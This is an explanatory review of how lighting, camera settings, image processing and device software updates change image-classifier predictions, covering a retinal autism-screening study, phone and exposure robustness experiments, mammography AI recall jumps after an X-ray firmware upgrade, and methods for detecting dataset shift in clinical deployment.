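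The ADOS-2 result could be evidence of a retinal signal, since 0.74 is better than guessing in a group with shared capture conditions. But the result is uncertain. The interval ran from 0.52 to 0.90 when the team held back 20% of the children instead of 15%, and from 0.55 to 1.00 when it held back 10%. Children with more severe symptoms may also find it harder to keep still, and a network could pick up the resulting blur.

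### Why the team's checks could not settle it

Kim and colleagues checked their result with tenfold cross-validation, which trains a network ten times and leaves out a different tenth of the training data each time. They also tried three sizes of test set. All these splits divided the same two collections, so they could not expose a shortcut, just as random splits could not in the skin clinic.

The researchers also trained networks only on photographs of younger children, starting with the 4-year-olds, and the scores stayed just as high. The team took this to suggest that screening might work from age 4, but the networks could also have learned a shortcut. The 4-year-olds were only a fraction of the 958 children, and according to Marty and colleagues' account of simplicity bias, networks trained on few examples will rely on a simple cue. But a large and obvious difference in the retina would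 produce the same result.

Kim and colleagues based their biological interpretation on heat maps, which they used to rank the parts of each photograph by importance. They then blacked out the least important parts step by step. The AUROC was still 1.00 when only 10% of the image remained, an area that contained the optic disc, the pale spot where nerve fibres leave the eye. The severity networks needed 70% of the image to reach an AUROC of 0.70. Kim and colleagues connect the disc to earlier reports of a thinner nerve fibre layer in autistic people, because that layer tends to be thicker when the disc is larger.

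A heat map shows which pixels a network relies on, but not which property of those pixels it uses. In the COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues, the maps helped because the letters on the X-rays occupied a distinct part of the image. A colour cast or a change in sharpness covers the whole picture, and a network will respond to it wherever it shows most clearly. The optic disc is a likely place because it is bright, has a distinct edge and is crossed by large blood vessels. Ten per cent of a 224 by 224 image is still about 5,000 pixels, which is more than enough to measure an average colour.

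**Low uncertainty** was the other reassurance. For each picture, the team calculated the entropy of the prediction. With p for the predicted chance of autism:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty score is 0 when a network gives one answer all the probability and 1 when it gives both answers equal probability. It averaged 0.01 on the test pictures (about 99.9% confidence) and 0.8 on 962 photographs of diseased eyes from a public dataset (about 76% confidence). Kim and colleagues concluded that the networks could recognise unfamiliar material. But the public photographs differed from the hospital's in source as well as disease, so networks that relied on capture conditions should also have been less confident on them. Agreement among the five networks doesn't rule out that reliance, because all five were trained on the same confounded pictures.

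The article also reports excellent calibration, meaning that the predicted probabilities matched how often the predictions were right. Its evidence includes a Brier score of 0. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), but the team may have entered yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. In the severity results, accuracy was 0.66 for the ADOS-2 and 0.48 for the SRS-2, and the Brier scores were 0.34 and 0.52, exactly the shares of wrong answers. The formula gives this result for yes-or-no answers. If the team used them for the main task too, the Brier score of 0 only restates the perfect accuracy.

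### Is a perfect score plausible?

Thinking Person's Guide to Autism also argues that the network's perfect agreement with the existing diagnoses is suspicious. Doctors miss some autistic children, so a network that had really learned to recognise autism should have flagged at least one of the 479 controls.

The argument has some force, but the test set may have contained no undiagnosed autistic children. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 36 American children is autistic, and they excluded any control with a known diagnosis. If 1 in 100 of the remaining controls had undiagnosed autism, the whole control group would contain about five such children. A test set with 72 controls would have nearly an even chance of containing none.

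Other biological measures of autism give a stronger reason to doubt the perfect score. The Transmitter's *Quest for autism biomarkers faces steep statistical challenges* explains that even when autistic and non-autistic people differ on average, their ranges almost always overlap, so any cutoff misclassifies someone. The Transmitter's *Biomarkers for autism, and more*, from August 2026, describes a large project across several centres whose two best measures, one from brain waves and one from eye movements, reliably separated the groups but varied a good deal between individuals. Autism takes many forms, so it would be very surprising if a single spot in the eye sorted every child correctly.

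### The case for a real difference

Kim and colleagues list the use of a single hospital as a limitation, but also as an advantage, because it let them control variation from photography settings. Using one hospital removes some differences, such as those between two countries' equipment, but capture conditions could still have differed because the pictures came from two departments and one group's files cover fifteen years.

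The biological evidence deserves more weight. Several studies that Kim and colleagues cite used depth-measuring scans rather than ordinary photographs and found a thinner nerve fibre layer in autistic people. An earlier Hong Kong study of retinal photographs from 46 autistic children and 24 controls reported that its program correctly identified 96% of the autistic children and 91% of the controls, with wide margins of error.

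Later studies with other instruments also found retinal differences associated with autism. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *Exploring autism via the retina*, Li and colleagues (2024) found markers in scans of retinal structure and blood vessels that distinguished autistic children from their peers, and Wang and colleagues (2025) could identify autistic children almost eight times in ten by mapping the retina's small vessels. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *Groundbreaking study highlights potential retinal marker that could identify sensory traits* describes a study in which the retina's electrical response to light varied with the severity of autism.

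These findings make it reasonable to expect some information about autism in the eye, but they describe average differences or moderate accuracy, so they do not make a perfect score more believable. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the scans measure things that a flat colour photograph records poorly. The networks could have reached the same score of 1.00 by learning a modest retinal sign along with a much stronger capture cue.

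A third possible explanation is that the networks learned a real feature of the eye that had nothing to do with autism or the camera. The controls were children with pictures on file in a hospital's eye department, and children usually go there for a reason. Kim and colleagues excluded eye diseases that could alter the retina, such as glaucoma, but their examples do not include short sight. Strong short sight stretches the retina and changes the appearance of the optic disc, so the networks could have used those changes to separate the groups if it was more common among the controls.

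### The same pattern in ADHD

In 2025, many of the same researchers published a study of retinal photographs and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The Asia Business Daily's *Severance Professor Chun Geuna's Team Develops AI to Screen for ADHD* reported an accuracy of 96.9%, but the figure is an AUROC of 0.969, according to the ADHD Evidence Project's detailed critique, *The Retina as a Mirror* (2026). The team recruited 323 children with ADHD within six months in 2022 but took the photographs of 323 controls from files covering 2007 to 2024. The model's AUROC for distinguishing ADHD from autism was only 0.63.

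If the autistic children's photographs came from the 2022 recruitment, as seems likely, the model did well when capture conditions differed between the groups and badly when they were similar. The ADHD Evidence Project goes too far in treating the low score as proof that the model was probably detecting technical quirks, because ADHD and autism often occur together and could affect the retina in similar ways. Still, the drop is hard to dismiss because it repeats, in a diagnostic task, the pattern seen in the severity tasks.

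The ADHD model worked from a program's measurements of features such as the width and density of blood vessels, not directly from pixels. ScienceAlert reported that denser vessels and certain changes in the optic disc were among the main signs of ADHD. Measuring features removes many faint traces of how a photograph was taken, but the measurements still depend on image quality. A sharper camera picks up thinner vessels, so the program could count more of them in a newer photograph of the same eye.

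*Retinal Thinning in Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* used depth scans to compare 50 people with ADHD and 50 controls. It found thinning near the centre of the retina but no significant difference in the optic nerve head, which appears in photographs as the optic disc. The thinning separated the groups only moderately well. A study this size could miss a small change in the disc, but these results don't support near-perfect screening.

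*RetinaMind* (Kang, 2026) reports 89% accuracy for a newer model that diagnoses autism and ADHD from retinal images. Kang, a high school student, won second place in a national science competition for the project, according to Smithsonian magazine's *This High Schooler Developed an A.I. Tool to Diagnose Autism and ADHD*. The poster does not give the source of the training photographs, so the result cannot count as independent support for the Seoul findings.

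### Tests that would decide

The most direct test would be to photograph non-autistic children in the room used for the autistic group, with the same camera and settings, and run the existing networks on the pictures. The networks should label most of these children autistic if they rely on the room or the camera, and almost none if they rely on the retina. Twenty children might be enough, because with a true false-positive rate of 1%, three or more errors would happen only about once in a thousand tries.

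The best children for this test would be those the psychiatry department had assessed and found not to be autistic. They would have reached the hospital by the same route as the autistic group, so the test would also deal with the problem of using eye patients as controls. The camera would have to be as it was in 2022, since a later firmware update could itself cause errors.

The hospital's archive might offer an easier test. Some of the autistic children may have visited the eye department before 2022 and been photographed under the same conditions as the controls. If the networks classified those children as autistic from the 2022 photographs but not from the old ones, the difference would have to come mainly from the photography, apart from any changes in the children's eyes as they grew.

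Neither test would measure how much retinal information remains without the capture cue. To measure that, researchers would have to photograph both groups in mixed order, in the same room and over the same months. They would then have to train new networks on those photographs and test them on photographs from another hospital that had also mixed its two groups.

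## How much do predictions change when only the light, the camera or the processing changes?

In the Seoul study, both the children and the capture conditions differed between the two groups. Other researchers have given a trained model several images of the same subject that differ only in how they were captured or processed. Changes in exposure and lighting can lower accuracy by tens of percentage points. Processing and compression usually lower it by only a few points, but they still change many individual predictions.

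### Five phones in front of one screen

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a room with blackout curtains. The screen showed 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and every phone photographed each one from five angles. The same pretrained network, MobileNetV2, then labelled all the photographs.

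The network's accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%. To check whether it got the same pictures right each time, the team measured instability, the share of subjects that a classifier labels correctly from at least one version of the picture and wrongly from at least one other. Across the five phones, instability was 14% to 17%. Some of this instability occurs even on a single phone. When one phone took two photographs of a water bottle moments apart, without anyone touching the phone, the network labelled one a water bottle and the other a bubble.

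To isolate the effect of processing, the team took raw files from two of the phones and converted each file in several ways. They used two image-editing programs, Photoshop and ImageMagick, as substitutes for different camera pipelines.

| What varied | Versions | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that converted the raw file | 2 | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.11% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 4 | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.66% |
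| JPEG quality (100, 85, 50) | 3 | 54.0% to 54.5% | 7.6% |

Pictures in the four formats looked almost identical. The phones' processors and operating systems hardly mattered. Running the network on five phones with the same stored pictures gave an instability of 0.64%. This instability disappeared with PNG files, so it probably came from differences in how the phones decode JPEG.

These rates can't be added together, because the same picture can be unstable in several tests. Comparing more versions of a picture also creates more chances for the predictions to differ, which makes the 14.11% from only two programs the most striking figure in the table.

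Cidon and colleagues conclude that image processing explains most of the disagreement between phones, but one of their tests weakens that conclusion. When they converted raw files from an iPhone and a Samsung phone with the same program, instability fell by only about a tenth compared with the phones' own JPEG files. The team suggests that the raw files may already have passed through part of each phone's image processing. The phones also had different sensors and lenses, and they could not all sit in the same spot on the mount. Small differences in position may matter, since Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, found that even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed when a picture moved by a few pixels.

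### Why the average hides the flips

With two versions of each picture, let b be the share that the classifier gets right only in the first version, and c the share that it gets right only in the second. Then

instability = b + c

difference in accuracy = b − c

If a network gets 7% of pictures right only in one version and another 7% right only in the other, its accuracy is the same on both versions, but whether it is right still depends on the version for 14% of the pictures. For ImageMagick and Photoshop, the two shares add up to 14.11% and differ by 4.79 percentage points, so the network got about 9.4% of the pictures right only after ImageMagick processed them and about 4.7% only after Photoshop did.

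Flips cancel in this way when a change has no consistent direction. Some pictures lie close to the boundary between two labels, and a slight change in the pixels pushes some of them across it one way and some the other. The confidence scores fit this explanation, because on most unstable pictures the network had low confidence and was about as confident when wrong as when right. Flips add up when a change pushes every picture the same way, as the 9% increase in red did in the skin clinic. They also add up when a change destroys information, because it turns many right answers into wrong ones and few wrong answers into right ones.

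Instability also depends on how hard the task is. The classifier gets an unstable picture wrong in at least one version, so instability between two versions cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. MobileNetV2 got almost half of the converted pictures wrong, so the limit on its instability was high. A classifier with 98% accuracy on both versions could have an instability of at most 4%.

### Lamps and camera settings

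Researchers at Seoul National University measured the largest effects in a series of experiments. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built the ImageNet-ES dataset by photographing 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room. They switched two ceiling lamps on and off and varied the camera's ISO, exposure time and aperture (the size of the lens opening), which gave 202,000 photographs. For the test half, they used 27 manual combinations of settings as well as automatic exposure.

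| Model | Original files | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

Photographing a screen could itself reduce accuracy, but by no more than the loss that remained with the best setting (last column), which was about 6 points for ResNet-50 and almost nothing for the two largest models. Most of the loss under automatic exposure must therefore come from the exposure. The larger models lost less accuracy, but they were also trained on much larger collections of images, so their size may not be the reason.

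Switching the ceiling lamps on or off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points under automatic exposure. With the camera settings fixed by hand, the difference reached 18.2 points for the most sensitive combination of model and setting, presumably because the camera could no longer compensate. The photographs were of a glowing screen, which supplies most of its own light, so they are a poor test of room lighting.

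*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of subjects that give off no light, taken under six combinations of lamps. Twelve models averaged 90.7% accuracy on the original files. With automatic exposure, they averaged 59.8% on the first dataset and 34.2% on the second. Both the type of subject and the lighting changed, so the larger drop cannot be attributed to the lamps alone.

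*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the loss could be recovered, using the vision-language encoder CLIP. CLIP scored 87.6% on the originals, but 49.0% and 37.7% on the automatic exposures in the two datasets. Methods that adapt the model or its input after the photograph has been taken raised these scores to 58.2% and 41.7% at most. Choosing several of the 27 manual exposures and combining their predictions by vote raised them to 87.9% and 67.3%. On the first dataset, the camera therefore had access to almost all the information needed, but automatic exposure did not record it in a form CLIP could use. On the second, the score was still 20 points below that on the originals.

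### The same sensor readings, processed differently

Two photographs of the same subject always differ slightly in noise and position. In *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022) avoided those differences by processing the same raw readings in different ways. They collected microscope images of white blood cells and drone images of cars, then ran every file through twelve software pipelines, which combined three demosaicing methods, two sharpening methods and two kinds of noise reduction. They trained a network on each pipeline's output and tested it on the output of all twelve.

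When the pipeline changed between training and testing, average accuracy on the blood cells fell from 0.82 to 0.80. Most changes did little harm, but one combination of demosaicing, sharpening and noise reduction caused a much larger drop. The drone network's task was to outline cars. Its average overlap score, which is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the area that either covers, fell from 0.71 to 0.65. The pipelines didn't include compression or adaptive phone software, so a major firmware revision might have a larger effect.

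The team then searched for the settings that would reduce a trained network's accuracy the most while changing the pictures as little as possible. The blood cell classifier was most vulnerable to changes in noise reduction and in the black level, the small value that the chip subtracts from every reading. In one comparison, the altered noise reduction changed the pixels almost twice as much as the altered black level, yet reduced accuracy by about a third less. Altered sharpening changed the pixels without reducing accuracy. Because the search looked for the worst case, it doesn't show how often a real device would produce the harmful settings.

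Researchers often skip the raw files and add artificial blur, noise or other effects to finished pictures. Oala and colleagues found that standard effects of medium strength reduced the blood cell accuracy to 0.55, a loss more than thirteen times that from changing the pipeline. The ratio depends on the strength chosen. Artificial effects can also mislead in the other direction, by overstating how much a change in training helps. When Baek and colleagues added stronger artificial changes to ResNet-50's training, its accuracy on artificially damaged pictures rose from 51.7% to 57.4%, while its accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell from 50.4% to 49.1%.

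### Does noise reduction help or harm?

None of these experiments ran the most direct test, which would be to train a model on photographs without noise reduction, then give it the same new photographs with and without noise reduction. All twelve of Oala and colleagues' pipelines reduced noise, so they show what happens when one method replaces another. One method took the middle value among neighbouring pixels, and the other took a weighted average.

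*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) provides indirect evidence on smoothing. It tested 11 vision-language models that answer written questions about pictures. A very slight blur, with a radius of half a pixel, raised average accuracy on a set of difficult questions by less than half a point, which the researchers attribute to noise or other incidental causes. Strong artificial grain lowered accuracy on an easier set by 5 to 13 points, depending on the model family.

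Noise reduction might therefore help with a very grainy picture if it removes more grain than detail, but these results do not show that it does. Lightly smoothing a clean picture seems nearly harmless when the classification depends on large objects, but it can be disastrous when the classification depends on fine variation, as it was for the hidden-message detector described earlier. Medical images could fall anywhere between these extremes. The worst-case search on blood cells suggests that a classifier can be sensitive to the strength of smoothing, but it does not show whether smoothing helps in general.

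### Changing the scanner

In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on images from one scanner maker, or group of makers, and tested them on images from another. They used seven public datasets that name the maker rather than scanning the same patients on two machines, which is expensive and, for X-rays and CT, means extra radiation. The patients differed as well as the scanners, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that holds the subject fixed.

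The average AUROC fell by 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-rays and 0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues suggest that the drop was smallest for CT because its imaging settings are more standardised. In MRI, the operator's timing settings directly change the contrast between tissues, and each scanner manufacturer also applies its own undisclosed processing.

The explanation is plausible, but the ranking rests on few cases. The MRI average is dominated by one prostate network trained on Siemens scans, whose score fell from 0.791 to 0.505, no better than guessing, on other makers' scans. Without that result, the average MRI loss would be only 0.034. The X-ray figure comes from one dataset, where the loss was 0.018 in one direction and 0.116 in the other. Several results varied by 0.05 or more between repeated runs. The study is stronger evidence that the effect varies greatly between tasks, and even between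 the two directions of one change.

### Vision-language models

Most recent tests of models that answer questions about images use digitally altered pictures rather than new photographs. Saxena and colleagues applied 49 kinds of alteration, most of them at three strengths. On their easier set of 869 questions, the nine models in the main comparison answered 85% to 91% correctly when the pictures were unaltered.

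Under mild alterations, 1.79% of answers changed from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right, so the corrections offset more than half of the new errors in the average accuracy. Under strong alterations, the figures were 6.33% and 1.78%, so the corrections offset a much smaller share.

Compression had little effect. Even at JPEG quality 20, which visibly damages the image, between 0.8% and 4.3% of answers went from right to wrong, depending on the model. Reducing the brightness to a tenth turned between 2.5% and 6.6% of answers from right to wrong. The average drop in accuracy from darkening is less clear, because the paper gives 1.6 points for all nine models in one place and 4.0 points for the three Qwen models in another. Darkening a finished file also degrades an image much less than taking the photograph in dim light, because it adds neither sensor noise nor the blur of a long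 exposure.

Changes to the arrangement of pixels did far more damage. Enlarging pictures by interpolation lowered scores by up to 34 points at the highest strength. The mildest setting of "glass blur", which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1 points on average and harmed several models more than the stronger settings did. Saxena and colleagues suggest that these changes disrupt the small square patches into which most such models divide a picture. If so, an update that changes how a device resizes pictures could affect predictions more than one that makes it compress them harder.

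Compression can still matter for some tasks when average losses are low. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) reports that differences in JPEG quality above 70, which people can hardly see, considerably reordered the models on a test in which they must compare points marked on a picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models affected. When models have similar scores, a few changed answers are enough to change their order.

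Small models can be much less stable. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), Qwen3-VL-2B changed its answer on 37.6% of pictures under at least one of several mild edits, such as a shift, a crop or a rotation. These edits change the framing, not the capture conditions, and the percentage rises as more edits are tried. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (September 2026) proposes a way to restore the original answer after a change of exposure, blur or recompression, but the method needs separate calibration for each model, dataset and kind of change.

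### Do visible changes cost more?

Replacing the best manual exposure with automatic exposure lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by almost 48 points, whereas changing the file format moved MobileNetV2's accuracy by 1.3 points at most. The exposure change must also have flipped at least that share of ResNet-50's answers, since instability can never be smaller than the difference in accuracy. The nearly invisible format change made 9.66% of pictures unstable, more than seven times the largest difference in accuracy. Someone who checked only average accuracy would notice the exposure problem but miss most of the instability caused by the format change.

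How a picture looks to a person is an unreliable guide to how a model will handle it. Automatic exposure, which aims to please human viewers, gave some of the worst results in the 2025 experiments by Baek and colleagues. Under three of the lighting arrangements, a version of ResNet-50 did best on exposures so dark or bright that people might struggle to make out details. It scored 64% to 67% on these, compared with 20% to 49% on exposures chosen automatically or to suit people.

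Changing the whole camera usually introduces both visible and invisible differences, as it did in Ramos and colleagues' pairs of phone and older-camera photographs. How much the change worsens a model's predictions therefore cannot be inferred from the size of any one difference, and has to be measured with the model and devices in question.

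## What happens to a classifier in service when the device's software is updated?

The most informative example from a clinical service is an accidental finding in Aberdeen, where researchers were testing whether a commercial program for finding breast cancer would work for NHS Grampian, the public health service in north-east Scotland. A software upgrade to the X-ray machines roughly tripled the share of women the program would have called back, although the program had not changed and the human readers did as well as before.

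### An upgrade in Grampian

The program, Mia, takes the four standard X-ray images of a woman's breasts and returns a score from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold, Mia recommends calling her back. The researchers ran it on 55,916 screenings from April 2016 to March 2019. Human readers had already made the decisions, so Mia's errors affected nobody.

At the threshold Mia's maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women screened. The service's real recall rate was 5.0%. Mia's AUROC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, but the threshold was wrong. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from several manufacturers, including Hologic, which made Grampian's machines, but had never evaluated it on the model Grampian used. The company then chose a new threshold using a sample of Grampian's screenings.

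On four of the five machines, Mia's recall rate jumped partway through the study, on a different date for each machine. The image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
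| Screen-detected cancers that the first reader flagged | 85.4% | 87.9% |

The staggered dates make this strong evidence that the upgrade was the cause, because a change in the season or in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time. But nobody X-rayed the same women under both versions. The upgrade also contained several enhancements that could have altered the images, and the researchers did not establish which one mattered.

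To correct this, Kheiron set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. On the 45,444 screenings that Kheiron had not used to set the thresholds, Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%. Mia flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that the service had found at screening, compared with 261 for the first human reader. It also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a woman has been told her images are clear.

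A recall rate of 13.0% is still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%, and above the UK limit of 9%. The program flagged 47 of the 138 interval cancers, well above the 18 or so it would have caught by flagging 13% of women at random. But 15 of the 47 came from a group of 56 in which experts could see no lesion on the earlier images even in hindsight, and calling those women back might not have led to a diagnosis.

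### How a small shift multiplies the recalls

In a screening program, few women score above the threshold. Suppose healthy women's scores follow a bell curve and 5% of them exceed the threshold, which is then 1.645 standard deviations above the average. If new software raises every score by 0.6 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.045 standard deviations above the new average, and 14.8% of healthy women score above it.

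Suppose also that women with cancer score 2.5 standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread. The AUROC is then about 0.96 both before and after the upgrade, because the upgrade doesn't change the order of the women's scores.

| Change in every score | Healthy women called back | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Down 0.6 standard deviations | 1.2% | 60% |
| None | 5.0% | 80% |
| Up 0.6 standard deviations | 14.8% | 93% |

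If Mia's scores followed a bell curve, raising the recall rate from 11% to 31%, figures near the middle of the ranges in Grampian, would take a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations. The scores may not follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough estimate.

An upward shift in the classifier's scores is easy to notice because the clinic recalls many more healthy women. A downward shift is harder to notice because the lower recall rate looks like an improvement, and the missed cancers may take years to appear.

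Differences between devices can cause the same silent loss. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran another commercial program, which scores each case from 0 to 100, on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. With a threshold of 23 for all devices, the program flagged 23.5% of women X-rayed on a Siemens machine but only 5.0% of those X-rayed on a Philips one, and it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips images.

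The best thresholds were 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. Even at the Philips threshold, the program missed 8 of the 33 cancers imaged on Philips devices, and Blum and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to stop using AI on some devices. The numbers are too small to show whether they should. The average of the program's sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) and specificity (the share of cancer-free women it does not flag) was 84.6% for Philips and 86.8% for GE, with wide margins of error. The team also chose each threshold on the same women it used for testing, which inflates all three results.

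### New machines in London, and a pause in Grampian

Google's breast-screening program had a similar problem when it moved from old images to new ones. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested it on 115,973 British screenings, mostly from 2015 and 2016. They then ran it on 9,266 women at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it influence any decision.

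The team had set the thresholds on the older data. After about two weeks, the program's recall rates at the two services were 11.3% and 12.3%, while the first human readers called back 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had aimed to stay within two percentage points of the human rate, so it raised the thresholds. The program's rates then fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the human readers' rate was 4.7% at both services, so the program met the target at only one of them. The AUROC was 0.98 both in the older data and in the trial.

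Kelly and colleagues attribute the problem to changes during the eight years between the two sets of images. The services had introduced newer X-ray machines, the human readers had begun recalling fewer women, and the mix of cases had changed. The change in the readers only makes the program's recall rate look high by comparison, but newer machines can raise the program's scores. The older data hinted at this effect: the program recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on the Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Grampian, and 6.3% of those X-rayed on its predecessor. Different women were X-rayed on each model, so the machines may not explain the whole gap. The London trial is therefore good evidence that thresholds become outdated, but weaker evidence than Grampian's about the effect of any single change to a device.

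In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), de Vries, Lip and colleagues used a later version of Mia during routine screening in Grampian in 2023. Because of the earlier experience, the service paused all changes to its X-ray machines' hardware and software during the study. Kheiron advised recalibrating the program before the study began, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team reused thresholds derived from the older images.

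Mia then flagged 14.6% of the 10,889 women, compared with 13.0% before. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or a change in the machines' software between the two studies may explain the increase. In a group of that size, sampling error alone would seldom move the rate by more than about 0.7 percentage points, so something had probably changed, but the new version of Mia or a different mix of women could also be the cause. Mia was still useful, because human readers who reviewed the cases that only it had flagged found 11 cancers that routine reading had missed.

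*Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* suggests that people can't serve as a check on the images, even though the readers' results in Grampian were steady. The 2025 analysis covers 28,278 mammograms and 11 leading programs from an open competition, along with a combined version of those programs. Settings such as X-ray exposure and the force used to compress the breast were associated with differences of up to 10 percentage points in sensitivity and 5 in specificity, but the differences often weren't the same for programs and radiologists. Higher exposure was associated with lower specificity for the combined program but had no clear effect on radiologists. Stronger compression was associated with slightly lower specificity for radiologists but had no clear effect on the combined program. Since thicker breasts generally need more exposure,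 some of these associations may reflect differences between the women rather than the settings, even after statistical adjustment.

There seems to be no published case of a phone camera update disrupting an image classifier in service. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because Grampian had a steady stream of images from the same five machines and a known outcome for most of the women, and few phone apps have either. Loison and colleagues found differences between versions of iOS that make such a failure plausible, but the phones and scenes they compared also differed.

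### Noticing the change

The surest way to monitor a classifier is to compare its outputs with the correct answers. In breast screening, it may take three years to learn whether a woman who was not called back had cancer. Screening services therefore monitor what they can measure immediately, such as the recall rate, the classifier's scores and the images.

A monitor of this kind has detected a changed instrument in real use, though not a camera. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a program at Clalit Health Services that predicts which patients will need hospital care, partly from blood tests. In mid-2023 its monitoring system detected a shift in the values of one test, which investigators traced to a new testing kit that Clalit had introduced that March. The test had little weight in the predictions, so the change did little damage in the months before the alarm.

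**Testing the scores** means comparing recent ones with a reference set from a period when the classifier was known to work. A common choice, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between the shares of old and new scores that fall below the same value. For the bell curve that moved by 0.6 standard deviations, that gap is about 0.24. With 2,000 reference scores and 100 new ones, chance alone would produce a gap above 0.14 only about 5% of the time, so the test would nearly always detect the shift. The test would need roughly 2,800 new scores to have an even chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, which would raise the recall rate from 5% to 6.1%.

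**Testing the images** can reveal changes that leave the scores alone. A program compares an encoder's output for the old pictures with its output for the new ones. One measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, is based on how similar pairs of pictures are:

discrepancy² = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If nothing has changed, a new picture resembles the old ones as much as it resembles other new ones, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the program shuffles the pictures between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much.

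In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues compared tests on a classifier's scores with tests on the images, using chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They created artificial changes by altering the mix of scanners, of men and women, or of sick and healthy people. With 250 mammogram examinations, the score tests detected only 25% of the changes in scanner mix, while the image tests detected at least 80% with every trained encoder. When the share of sick people changed, the score tests did better, and the image tests detected fewer than half of the changes. With 1,000 images, the two tests combined detected more than 80% of changes of nearly every kind.

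The combined test raised a false alarm about 5% of the time on most collections and somewhat more often on the mammograms. At the 5% rate, a hospital that ran the test every week on new images would get two or three false alarms a year.

These results may be too optimistic for a software update, because two makes of scanner can differ more than two versions of one scanner's software. The best encoders in the comparison were self-supervised, and Ramos and colleagues found that encoders of this type generally retain the least information about processing. A monitor built on one could therefore miss an update that affects a classifier. Sample size also mattered in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), which tested monitoring tools on aerial and satellite pictures. Detection generally improved with more images per test, but some methods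 needed far more images than others.

Images can change without the classifier getting worse. Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, combined image features, model outputs and file metadata into one index and tracked it across 90,581 chest X-ray examinations at a Boston hospital. The index compared each 30-day period with the last three months of 2019. It rose sharply in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic reached the city, and never returned to normal.

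Counting from the state's declaration of emergency, the monitor gave no false alarms and missed 27 of 479 periods, largely because the first periods still contained many older images. While the index was high, the classifier became worse at detecting an enlarged heart, better at detecting cloudy areas in the lungs, and changed little at detecting fluid build-up. An alarm is therefore a good reason to check a classifier, but it doesn't reliably show how the classifier's performance has changed. The test also covered only one event, which changed the patients as well as the images, so it is weak evidence of how the monitor would respond to an upgrade.

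Monitoring only a classifier's confidence can also miss an update that matters. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, used CT scans reconstructed twice from the same raw data, once with a soft filter and once with a sharp one. A program that finds and measures lung nodules was equally confident about them in both versions. But its measurements changed, and 8 of 155 nodules moved into a different size category, which can alter the recommended follow-up.

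### Telling a new camera from new patients

An alarm doesn't show what caused it, and the wrong remedy can do harm. If a clinic's recall rate doubles because of a software upgrade, the clinic should raise the classifier's threshold, but if the rate doubles because twice as many people are ill, a higher threshold would make the classifier miss some of them.

Roschewitz and colleagues separate the two possibilities in stages:

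1. Their program estimates from the classifier's scores how common the disease is in the new images.
2. It draws a new reference set from the old images with the same share of sick people.
3. It repeats the image test. If the difference has gone, the program attributes the alarm to the disease rate.
4. If the difference remains, the images themselves have changed. The program then repeats the test on the scores to see whether the disease rate changed as well.

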